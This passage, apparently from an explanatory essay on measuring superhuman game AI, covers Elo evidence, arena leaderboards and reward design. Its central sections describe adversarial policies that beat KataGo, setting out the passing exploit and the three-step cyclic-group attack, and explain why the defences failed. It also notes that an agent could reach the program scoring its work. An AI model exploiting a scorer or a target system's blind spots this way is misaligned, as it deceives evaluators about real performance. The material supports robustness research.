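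The 60–0 score is much better evidence. A perfect score puts no upper limit on the Elo lead, and the 95% bound corresponds to a lead of at least 516 points over the average opponent. Ke Jie lost three of those games and all three in May, and those six games alone give a lower bound of 61% on AlphaGo's chance of beating him. He lost the first game in May by only half a point, but the margin is a poor guide to how close he came to winning, because AlphaGo was not rewarded for winning by more.

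The bounds assume that the program has the same chance of winning every game and that one game does not affect the next. Lee could learn about AlphaGo between games, so this isn't quite true. The bounds also depend on which games are counted. Fan and AlphaGo also played five informal games at a faster pace, which AlphaGo won only 3–2. Including them lowers the bound for Fan's match from 55% to 49%.

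### Chains of comparisons

AlphaGo Zero's published matches were all against other programs, so the evidence that it is superhuman is indirect. Master, an earlier version, beat professionals 60–0, and AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11. Google DeepMind (2017) put the successive versions on one Elo chart, with about 3,100 for the version that beat Fan, 3,700 for the one that beat Lee, 4,800 for Master and over 5,000 for AlphaGo Zero. With a lead of 1,100 points, Master should lose about two games in 1,000 to the version that beat Lee.

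The chain is convincing here because the program won by a wide margin at each step, but the rating formula wrongly assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time, each player scores 50% overall. All three then get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even game between any two of them. Something like this happens in Go, where a program trained only to exploit KataGo can beat it and still lose to amateurs.

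Ratings also depend on the pool of players. Adding 500 points to everyone in a pool changes none of the predicted results, so ratings from two pools can't be compared until some player or program connects them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* shows how unreliable that connection can be. It estimated how one version of AlphaZero would rate among human professionals by linking it to weaker programs, linking those programs to human ratings, and assuming that the rating differences could be added. Three such chains gave the same program ratings of 3,813, 3,419 and 3,174, on a scale where the best human in 2022 had 3,845. Against that human, the program would be expected to score 45% at the highest rating and 2% at the lowest.

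The first chain implies that the program is nearly superhuman, while the last implies that it is no match for the top player. Even a short direct match would have been far more informative.

### The Stockfish dispute

Chess programs had been far stronger than people for years, so DeepMind tested AlphaZero against another program, Stockfish. People later argued about whether the match was fair to Stockfish. In the first match, each side had one minute per move. Silver and colleagues ran Stockfish with 64 threads and 1 GB of hash, the memory where it stores positions it has already analysed. AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them as White.

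*Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* quotes the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who called the match "dishonest" because Stockfish had no opening book, a store of prepared opening moves. He still thought AlphaZero would have won, though by less. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the rival program Komodo, said AlphaZero had in effect built its own opening book in training. *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, reposted by Pineta, gives further objections from Tord Romstad, a Stockfish developer. He said Stockfish has code for deciding when a move deserves extra time, which was useless with a fixed minute per move. He added that the version was a year old and ran with far more threads than anyone had properly tested.

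Because these objections concerned the match conditions, DeepMind could answer them with another match. In the rematch each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with 32 GB of hash and had tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero won again. It also beat a newer Stockfish and a Stockfish with a strong opening book. With the book, though, Stockfish won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero played Black. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero.

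AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57.45% in the rematch, so its lead fell from 100 Elo points to 52. Nakamura was probably right about the margin, although DeepMind had also updated AlphaZero between the matches. The Elo figure understates how one-sided the rematch was because, as Silver and colleagues had already noted, frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess. Only 161 of the 1,000 games had a winner, and AlphaZero won 96% of those.

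McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, considered the rematch conclusive but noted that questions about the hardware remained. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's TPU chips. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, compare the speed of one chip to that of a powerful consumer graphics card, but caution that the designs are not directly comparable. There is no neutral way to give the two programs equal computing power, so the result holds for these programs on these machines.

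### Shin Jin-seo's handicap match

Once a program wins nearly every even game, more even games reveal little about how far ahead it is. Giving the human a handicap makes the games closer, so a match can measure the gap. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo and began each with two black stones already on the board. Korea JoongAng Daily estimated that this head start was worth roughly 18 points.

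Shin lost the first game of his handicap match against KataGo, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5. The International Business Times headline, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, leaves out the handicap, so someone who read only the headline could conclude that people had caught up with AI. The article itself explains the handicap and quotes Shin's view that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible.

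The other conditions also favoured Shin. In *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported that he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin had also studied KataGo for months, according to The Korea Times.

Three games are too few to measure the size of the gap precisely. By the method used above, the 2–1 result implies that Shin's true win rate with two stones is above 14%, and the equivalent upper limit is 98%. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with this handicap. Before the match he had never beaten an equally strong program in practice, even with two stones. Some analysts had suggested that he might need six stones.

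Broadcasters' software gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of each game. In the first game, the estimate briefly rose above 99% before he made a serious mistake in one corner and lost. The programs that make such estimates learned from games in which both sides played at a program's level. A high estimate therefore means that the position is winning for a player of that strength, but a person could still lose it.

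### Ten weeks on a public ladder

The strongest statistical evidence from 2026 comes from Generals.io, a less famous online strategy game in which each player builds an army on a grid and tries to capture the opponent's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that, like AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from the results of its own games. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

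They then entered it for two months on the game's public ladder, where the site's software chose its opponents. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings. Straka and colleagues point out that the standings are one continuous record, not ten independent tests.

| Opponents | Wins | Losses | Win rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All humans | 877 | 192 | 82.0% | 79% |
| Humans rated 100 or above | 110 | 48 | 69.6% | 63% |
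| Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 73.8% | 68% |
| shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 64.0% | 51% |

The last two opponents shared the highest rating any human reached in that period, and the community regards Mithraaaa as the best player ever. These bounds come from the same method as the ones for AlphaGo. The 64% score is stronger evidence of superiority than AlphaGo's 80% against Lee, because luck affects the result of 50 games much less than the result of five.

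The researchers also recalculated all players' ratings from the 173,776 ranked games played on the ladder during those two months. The program came first at every value of K, but how certain its lead was depended on K. With K at 10, it led by 154 points, and the chance that some other player was rated at least as high was 0.3%. With K at 40, it led by 156 points, but that chance was 25%. A rating reflects roughly the last 400/K games, so with K at 40 it depends on about ten games and changes a lot with each winning or losing streak.

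This program is superhuman in the sense that it reliably beats the best people, though the best human player won about a quarter of their games. Some of its advantage may come from speed, because turns last half a second and a program can act on every turn without getting tired.

### When people vote instead

Chatbot Arena applied the same arithmetic to language models. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better one. By January 2024 the site had collected about 243,000 conversations with 50 models. It has since changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena.ai. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that the site first published Elo scores and then switched to a Bradley–Terry fit because the fit gives better statistical estimates.

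*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes arena ratings as a natural use of the formula, with each model as a player and each vote as the result of a match. The formula is harder to interpret in reward models, where each answer to each question would have to be a player. But even in an arena, each result is one visitor's opinion, and a vote for a wrong answer raises a model's rating just as a vote for a correct one does.

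Voters may also prefer a style of writing whatever the content. *RSI Arena* (2026), which follows Arena.ai's method, therefore adds a term to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = ln 10 × (R_A − R_B) / 400 + style term

Suppose two models are equally good, but one's writing style adds 0.3 to its score through the style term. That model will win 57% of the votes, and without the correction it would appear 52 Elo points stronger, the same as AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish in the rematch. The correction removes this advantage, but someone has to decide which features of an answer are only style, and visitors may have good reasons to like a clearly laid-out answer. Go doesn't have this problem because a win counts as 1 regardless of style.

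The confidence intervals around a vote-based rating can be narrow even when voters are consistently wrong. *Chatbot Arena* notes that its method still gives valid intervals when the votes don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but those intervals describe the uncertainty in the ratings that best fit the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised the ranking on other grounds. It examined ways the site's practices broke the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that the comparisons are an unbiased sample. The most widely discussed criticism was that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

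Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if no version is better than the others. A rating based on about 1,200 votes against evenly matched models has a standard error of roughly 10 Elo points, so the best of ten equally good versions will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. A Go program's developer could inflate its rating in the same way by publishing only its good matches. But the program would lose the extra points in its next matches, and so would a language model if the site kept collecting votes on it.

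Adding more votes does not correct voters' mistakes, but using experts as judges reduces some of them. In GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in September 2025, professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their work, such as writing a legal brief. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its own GPT-5.2 won or tied in about 71%. Newer models have since replaced both.

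"Won or tied" is a more generous measure than a chess score, which counts a tie as half a win. If a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons with human professionals, ties 30 and loses 30, it has won or tied 70%. Its chess score would be 55%, a lead of only 35 Elo points.

A result above 50% on the chess measure would show that experts prefer the model's work to their colleagues'. That would be good evidence that the model is useful, and the blind comparison keeps graders from favouring people. But the graders read a legal brief without seeing whether it wins the case. If a model used an argument that most lawyers dismiss but judges accept, the graders would probably mark the brief down, as professionals might have marked down Move 37, and the model would score lower even though its brief was better.

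## Positions where superhuman Go programs lose to simple attacks

A match tests a program against opponents who are trying to play good Go, but an opponent who only wants to beat one particular program can play quite differently. In 2022 researchers trained a small network solely to beat KataGo. The network won nearly every game, although human beginners could beat it.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

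In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, researchers froze the strongest well-tested KataGo network of mid-2022 so that it could not learn from the games. They then trained a second network, the adversary, by having it play against the frozen one. The adversary was small and needed about a 48th as much arithmetic as KataGo to evaluate a position. Like any Go player, it could only place stones or pass. The researchers needed to run KataGo's network on positions of their choice but did not need to see its weights.

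The training loop was close to KataGo's, with two main changes. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because copying KataGo's moves would not have taught it to beat KataGo. Its search used KataGo's network, rather than its own, to predict KataGo's replies.

The second change matters because a normal search looks for moves that work against good replies. Suppose a move wins the game if the opponent ignores it and loses otherwise. A normal search rejects the move because the right reply defeats it. If KataGo's network would ignore the threat nine times in ten, the adversary's search gives the same move a 90% chance of winning.

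An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full KataGo and learn little. The researchers therefore trained it first against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo, and moved to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games.

### A win that depends on the scoring rules

When KataGo played without search, at about the level of a weak professional, the first adversary won 99.9% of their games. Training the adversary took 20 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary claimed one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. It waited for KataGo to pass, then passed too, which ended the game.

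The Tromp–Taylor rules explain why this works. Suppose KataGo surrounds a region of 150 points that contains three stray enemy stones. Human players would remove the stones as dead and give KataGo all 150 points. Under Tromp–Taylor rules the stones stay on the board, and the empty points around them count for neither side because they touch both colours. KataGo gets nothing for the region and the adversary gets 3 points. The version of the rules used in these tests removed stray stones from areas that KataGo could not lose even by passing on every turn, but KataGo stopped playing before its areas met that standard.

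In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, although it was one move from losing by 86.

Some people suggested that KataGo had passed out of politeness, as a person would in a game that is clearly won. The researchers reject this explanation because they had switched off the options that make KataGo pass like a human, and because KataGo had trained on the rules used in these games, which its network receives as an input. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that between a few percent and 20% of its training games used these rules or close variants.

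The losses were real under the rules KataGo used, but they are weak evidence about its judgment of Go, since most people would also have called those positions won. The attack stopped working once KataGo ran 32 simulations per move.

The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until every legal move lay inside territory it could not lose. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. But the patch created a new weakness in seki, a standoff in which the player who moves first loses stones. In one such position, the unpatched KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version had to move and lost by 25.5.

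### The 2025 LG Cup final

People also need an agreed set of rules and someone to apply them. In January 2025 Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who had lost to Master in 2017, played Byun Sang-il of South Korea in the best-of-three final of the LG Cup. Ke won the first game. At move 18 of the second, he captured a stone and did not put it on the lid of his bowl. He lost two points for this under a Korean rule revised two months earlier (Global Times, *‘Rule violation’ leads to loss for Chinese Go player Ke Jie*). He later did it again and forfeited the game.

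Under Korean scoring, it matters where captured stones go because players use them in the final count. Chinese scoring counts only what is on the board, so Chinese players have little reason to keep track of captured stones.

In the third game, the referee gave Ke another warning and two-point penalty, and Ke forfeited in protest, according to Asia Business Daily's *Defeat Brought by Repeating the Same Mistake*. Byun won the title. Ke complained mainly that the referee had stopped play during Byun's turn, which gave Byun extra time to think. The Chinese Weiqi Association also objected to the timing and disputed the result, Global Times reported.

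Five days later the Korea Baduk Association apologised and accepted that the Chinese players might not have had enough time to adapt, according to China Daily (2025). Global Times' *South Korea's Go association revises disputed rules after January’s controversy* (2025) reports that the association then abolished automatic forfeits, but a copy of its notice in the forum thread *LG Cup Gate* says that it suspended the penalties for international events in Korea and kept them for domestic ones until it had revised the rule.

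A referee can decide a Go game for reasons unrelated to the strength of the moves. Program developers avoid disputes over rulings by setting the rules before training and applying them in code the same way in every game. They still have to choose the rules, and the passing attack wins only under rules that leave dead stones on the board.

### The cyclic attack

The researchers then repeated the training against the patched KataGo, and the new adversary found a weakness unrelated to passing or scoring.

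A cyclic group is a group of stones that forms a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones. The attack builds one out of KataGo's own stones:

1. The adversary makes a small group in one part of the board, usually one that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones link up into a ring.
2. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
3. The adversary fills the ring's liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

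In one game the paper analyses, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary began to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

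A human would usually just capture the small group inside the ring, which has few liberties and no means of escape.

The adversary used 600 simulations per move and did well even when KataGo used far more:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

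The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 simulations. Running ten million takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last row is based on only 50 games, but the method used earlier for AlphaGo's matches still gives a lower bound of about 60% on the adversary's true win rate.

Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which the researchers estimated was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A later estimate is 10%, because KataGo's training turned out to have used more compute. A version of the adversary trained with about half as much compute won 94% of games at 4,096 simulations.

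The adversary still played Go at a novice's level. It earned a rank of about 17 kyu over more than 2,300 games on the public server KGS.

### Other programs and human attackers

The adversary also won a few games against programs it had never played. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142, both at settings that the researchers consider superhuman. These rates are low, but its search was still predicting KataGo's replies, and the other programs kept replying differently.

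Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then on KGS, a KataGo-based program whose operator had no connection to the researchers. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move.

Pelrine then gave the KGS bot a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in 2026 with a two-stone head start, so Pelrine's results don't measure how close people are to KataGo in normal play. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

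Professionals had trained and analyzed games with KataGo since 2019, and the researchers know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Wu knew that programs could misjudge rings, but positions with rings were rare, and nobody had shown that an opponent could create them at will.

### Attempts to fix it

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings, and he chose many of these positions by hand. The rules still decided who won those games, so he used human judgment only to choose what KataGo practised. By May 2023 the original adversary almost never won. After the researchers trained it further against the new KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations.

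Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), training new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives the results for one cyclic adversary per program. The last column compares the total computation used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the computation used to train the program it attacked.

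| Defence | Win rate at 4,096 simulations | Win rate at 65,536 | Attack's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 97% | – | 10% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| Same, to December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Same, to May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Different network architecture | – | 78% | 467% |

**Training on ring positions.** Each of the second to fourth rows has a different adversary, and the researchers cut short the training of the first one to meet a conference deadline, so the rising win rates do not mean that KataGo got worse. KataGo learned to beat each known attack. When Wu added positions from the December 2023 attack to the training, that attack's win rate against the next KataGo fell from 65% to 3%. But training an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computation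 used to train KataGo, then raised its win rate to 75%.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use rings. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations, but it did much worse when KataGo searched further.

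The researchers alternated between training an adversary to attack KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. In each defence round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries with a modest amount of search but still often lost to the ninth. Training the adversaries was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computation overall as training KataGo to resist them.

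To test whether the defence worked against new attacks, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary that had not taken part in the rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 simulations, with less than 5% of the defended program's computation, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore helped, mainly when KataGo searched more. It also weakened KataGo, since the original version won 66% of its games against the defended one, a lead of about 115 Elo points.

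KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. With 32,768 simulations per move, the transformer reached roughly the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. Even with twice as many simulations, it lost 78% of its games to a new adversary. The 467% in the table is misleading because most of it is the compute used to train the original adversary. Adapting that adversary took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

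Tseng and colleagues also call a system human-robust if there is no point at which an ordinarily skilled person could take over and reliably do much better. These programs fail that standard. KataGo would beat such a person in a normal game, but the person could take over before the ring is lost and save it.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them, so their results do not show how well the KataGo of 2025 or 2026 resists attack. Every network they tested beat the old attacks and lost to new ones, which makes optimism about later networks hard to justify without testing them against new attacks.

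### Average and worst-case strength

Average strength is how well a program does against the opponents it normally meets, while worst-case strength is how well it does against whichever opponent beats it most often. Ratings and matches measure average strength. KataGo's average strength is far above any human's, but its worst-case strength is low.

Self-play improves a program's average result against versions of itself. Suppose a ring of stones decides one self-play game in 10,000 and the program misjudges every ring. It would lose at most one game in 10,000 to this error, too few to show up in its rating. An opponent that can create a ring in nearly every game can use the same error to win nearly every game.

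Self-play may not correct the error even when a ring does appear, because the same network plays both sides. The attacker misses the chance to capture the ring and the defender does not protect it. The game then ends as the network predicted, so training on the result reinforces the wrong estimate.

The cyclic adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo. This is a clear counterexample to what some researchers had argued, that in games like Go, loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer as players improve. One might also have expected enough self-play to remove such weaknesses, because idealised versions of it provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

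### Why the programs misjudge rings

In Wu's explanation, the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone through its layers. This gives the right total for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the information can go round more than once without the network detecting that it has returned to the start. A ring with six liberties might then appear to have twelve or eighteen, and so seem safe.

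Tests of KataGo's network fit this explanation. The researchers broke the ring in various positions by changing a stone or two, without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. The difference was clearest in a few of the 256 channels in the network's 26th layer, and training on ring positions changed the same channels. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the misjudgment, though it does not show that the network is counting liberties twice.

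A transformer also misjudged rings, even on an 11-by-11 board, and at 512 simulations it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, although they allow that a much deeper transformer might do better. They also cite another group's finding that a network combining convolution with a transformer resisted ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, so architecture may still affect how severe the weakness is.

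KataGo fails to catch the mistake during a game because its search is limited. The researchers chose ten positions, each KataGo's last chance to save a game it went on to lose. With 1,600 simulations, it chose a losing move in all ten, but it found a winning move in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. With unlimited search, it would find a winning move every time.

But the adversary also learned to set up captures further in advance. When it trained against deeper searches, the average gap between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4. The researchers then gave KataGo a billion simulations per move in five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five. More search is therefore a useful but partial defence, because it relies on the same network to decide which moves to examine and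 who is winning.

The remaining possible cause is the training games. All the vulnerable programs whose training is public learned by self-play, and rings are rare in ordinary games. KataGo learned to handle particular rings once it practised them, so its network can represent the right answer. But lack of practice does not explain everything. After more than a year of training on rings, KataGo still lost to rings of a slightly different size or with different stones inside, which to a human look almost the same and are equally easy to defend against.

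Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in nearly all its games but fails on rings. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, but neither team trained a Go program that way, so the evidence that self-play is the cause comes mostly from ruling out other causes.

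## Games that lack a feature of Go and chess

DeepMind had already trained a program against a varied population of opponents in the video game StarCraft II, where plain self-play worked badly. StarCraft II lacks some of the features that helped win-based training succeed in Go and chess:

- The rules are closed, so a short program can list every legal move and decide who won.
- Simulation is cheap, exact and repeatable. A computer can play millions of games, and a simulated game of Go is a real game of Go.
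- Games are short and always end, so only a few hundred moves separate any decision from the result.
- There is one opponent, whose loss is the program's gain, and in self-play that opponent improves as the program does.
- The result is exactly what the designers want. Nobody who wants a strong Go program wants anything except wins.
- The program cannot act outside the board. It can place a stone or pass, but it cannot change the score or the rules.

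Each of the five games below lacks at least one of these features, but all five have the last one. A task that an AI agent does on a real computer may lack even the last, if the agent can access the program that scores its work.

### What self-play guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. Let v(x, y) be the first player's average result when they use strategy x and the opponent uses y. If x* and y* form an equilibrium, then for every x and y

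v(x, y*) ≤ v(x*, y*) ≤ v(x*, y)

The left side holds because the first player cannot gain by leaving x*. The right side holds because the opponent cannot gain by leaving y*, and in a zero-sum game a change that doesn't help the opponent doesn't hurt the first player. If the game is balanced, v(x*, y*) is zero, so a player who uses x* never loses on average, whoever the opponent is. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traces this result to a 1928 paper by John von Neumann. It adds that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind without human data, given enough computing power and memory.

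In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees that a player won't lose on average, but it may not win as much as possible against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick each option a third of the time. It only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, although always playing paper would win every round. The guarantee also applies only to a program that has reached the equilibrium, and KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack show that it has not.

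Outside two-player zero-sum games, the argument fails even for a perfect equilibrium. If the game is not zero-sum, an opponent who deviates from y* by habit or mistake may hurt both players. With three or more players, an equilibrium only ensures that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so two players may still be able to gain at a third's expense by changing together.

In cooperative games, a program trained by self-play can learn a convention that people don't follow. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each scores 1 if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, and 0 otherwise. Both conventions are equilibria. A program that happens to learn "left" scores 1 with copies of itself and 0 with people who keep right. More self-play will not reveal the problem, because the program already gets the highest possible score with itself. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021),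 in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the similar example of a self-driving car that has to follow human conventions at a four-way stop instead of its own solution.

### StarCraft II: hidden strategies and cycles

StarCraft II is a two-player zero-sum game, so the guarantee applies in principle. Players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all the opponent's buildings. They see only the parts of the map near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes DeepMind's program AlphaStar, which chooses among about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Its main reward was the result of the game, as in AlphaZero.

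This reward alone did little to help the program find new strategies. A program that fights well with ground units will at first do worse if it builds aircraft, because it has not learned to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct actions needed to use aircraft effectively.

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone placed it above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning then penalized AlphaStar for moving away from the imitation policy. In some games, it also rewarded AlphaStar for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order of the first 20 units and buildings. Vinyals and colleagues found this use of human data critical, so AlphaStar does not show that a program could learn StarCraft II from wins alone.

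Self-play can also go round in circles when strategies beat one another in a loop, as KataGo, its adversary and amateur players do. A program that always trains against its latest version may keep relearning the same few strategies. DeepMind's answer was a league of 12 agents, spread evenly over the game's three playable races:

- Three main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league. They played the remaining 15% mostly against opponents they had forgotten how to beat and old exploiters.
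- Three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, much like the adversaries that researchers later trained against KataGo.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The league picked each past opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p is a setting. If p is 2 and an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, they get 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. This rule makes the agent keep facing a rare strategy that beats it until its win rate against that strategy improves, whereas ordinary self-play would give the strategy little weight.

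After 44 days the league held almost 900 frozen players. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles among them that included an exploiter, and about 200 among main agents alone. More of the possible trios include an exploiter than not, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap. The main agents also did better over time against strategies kept out of their training. This is good evidence that the league made them more robust. But DeepMind tested them against people under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study them and search for a weakness the way Kellin Pelrine did with KataGo.

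In a real-time game, unlike in Go, a program can win by acting faster than any human can. DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it move a camera to see parts of the map in detail, as people do. An earlier version with looser limits and no camera had won all ten games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. A prototype with a camera then lost to MaNa.

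Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally accepted idea of fairness in such matches. They agreed on the limits with professionals and the game's developer, and TLO judged the result "very fair", although he was also an author of the paper. People still had to decide which wins would count as evidence of skill, even though the rules of StarCraft II determine who won.

AlphaStar's final agents had ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. To check their method, the researchers also calculated TLO's rating, which was 6,334. AlphaStar was therefore extremely strong but not clearly superhuman.

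### Dota 2: a result too far away

In Dota 2, two teams of five "heroes" compete to destroy the main building in the other's base. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, controlled all five heroes on its side. Teammates share what they see, so Bakhtin and colleagues treat the game as equivalent to a two-player zero-sum one. Dota 2 is difficult for win-based training because its games are long. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a typical game at 45 minutes and about 20,000 decisions, compared with 150 moves in Go.

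OpenAI Five discounted distant rewards, as MuZero did in Atari games. With a time horizon of H seconds, a reward t seconds away counts for about e^(−t/H) of its full value. At OpenAI's baseline horizon of 180 seconds, a win 45 minutes away counts for e^(−15), or about three ten-millionths, so the program would learn almost nothing from the final result about how to open a game.

OpenAI filled the gap with rewards for things that players generally agree are good or bad. The team set the weights at the start of the project from its own knowledge of the game and later made only minor changes. Some of them were:

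| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 for each hero |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 |
| Own hero dies | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 |

OpenAI set the reward for a kill at −0.6 because a kill also brings gold and experience, which the program was already rewarded for, and the total would otherwise be too large. OpenAI also subtracted the other team's average reward to keep the game zero-sum. Rewards other than the win shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of play, because heroes grow so powerful that rewards from late events would otherwise far outweigh those from early ones. A gain of 1,000 gold is worth 6 at the start and about 2.2 after 20 minutes.

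Some kinds of extra reward provably leave the best strategy unchanged. Berner and colleagues say their rewards follow that design only loosely and lack the guarantee, so a program could in principle collect more reward by gathering gold than by winning. OpenAI could detect such a problem because it judged the hand-made rewards by whether the program won matches. Despite these rewards, the program also departed from human habits. It moved heroes around the map more often than people do, and it attacked with badly wounded heroes when human players would usually have been cautious.

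OpenAI also ran a small experiment in which the program learned only from wins and losses, with the horizon raised to an hour. It reached 155 on a skill scale where a hand-written program scores about 100 and the version that beat the world champions scored 254. It learned much more slowly than with the extra rewards. Nobody ran this version at full scale, so the hand-made rewards may have saved computation without being necessary.

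In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, Team OG, 2–0. By the method used for AlphaGo's matches, two wins show only that its true win rate was above 22%. OpenAI then let the public play against the program, which won 7,215 of 7,257 games. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which the human side abandoned the game, its win rate was still 99.0%. Both sets of games used a reduced version of Dota 2 with 17 of its 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts chose which items the program bought.

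### Diplomacy: partners with other habits

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write orders for their units in secret and reveal them all at once. A unit can support another player's attack, so players need to cooperate even though only one can win. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk and have to signal through their moves. If nobody wins outright, a common scoring rule gives each player

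score = C² / (sum of C² over all seven players)

where C is the number of centres they hold. A player with 10 centres whose rivals hold 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 scores 100/230, or 43%. Seven equal players would average 14.3%.

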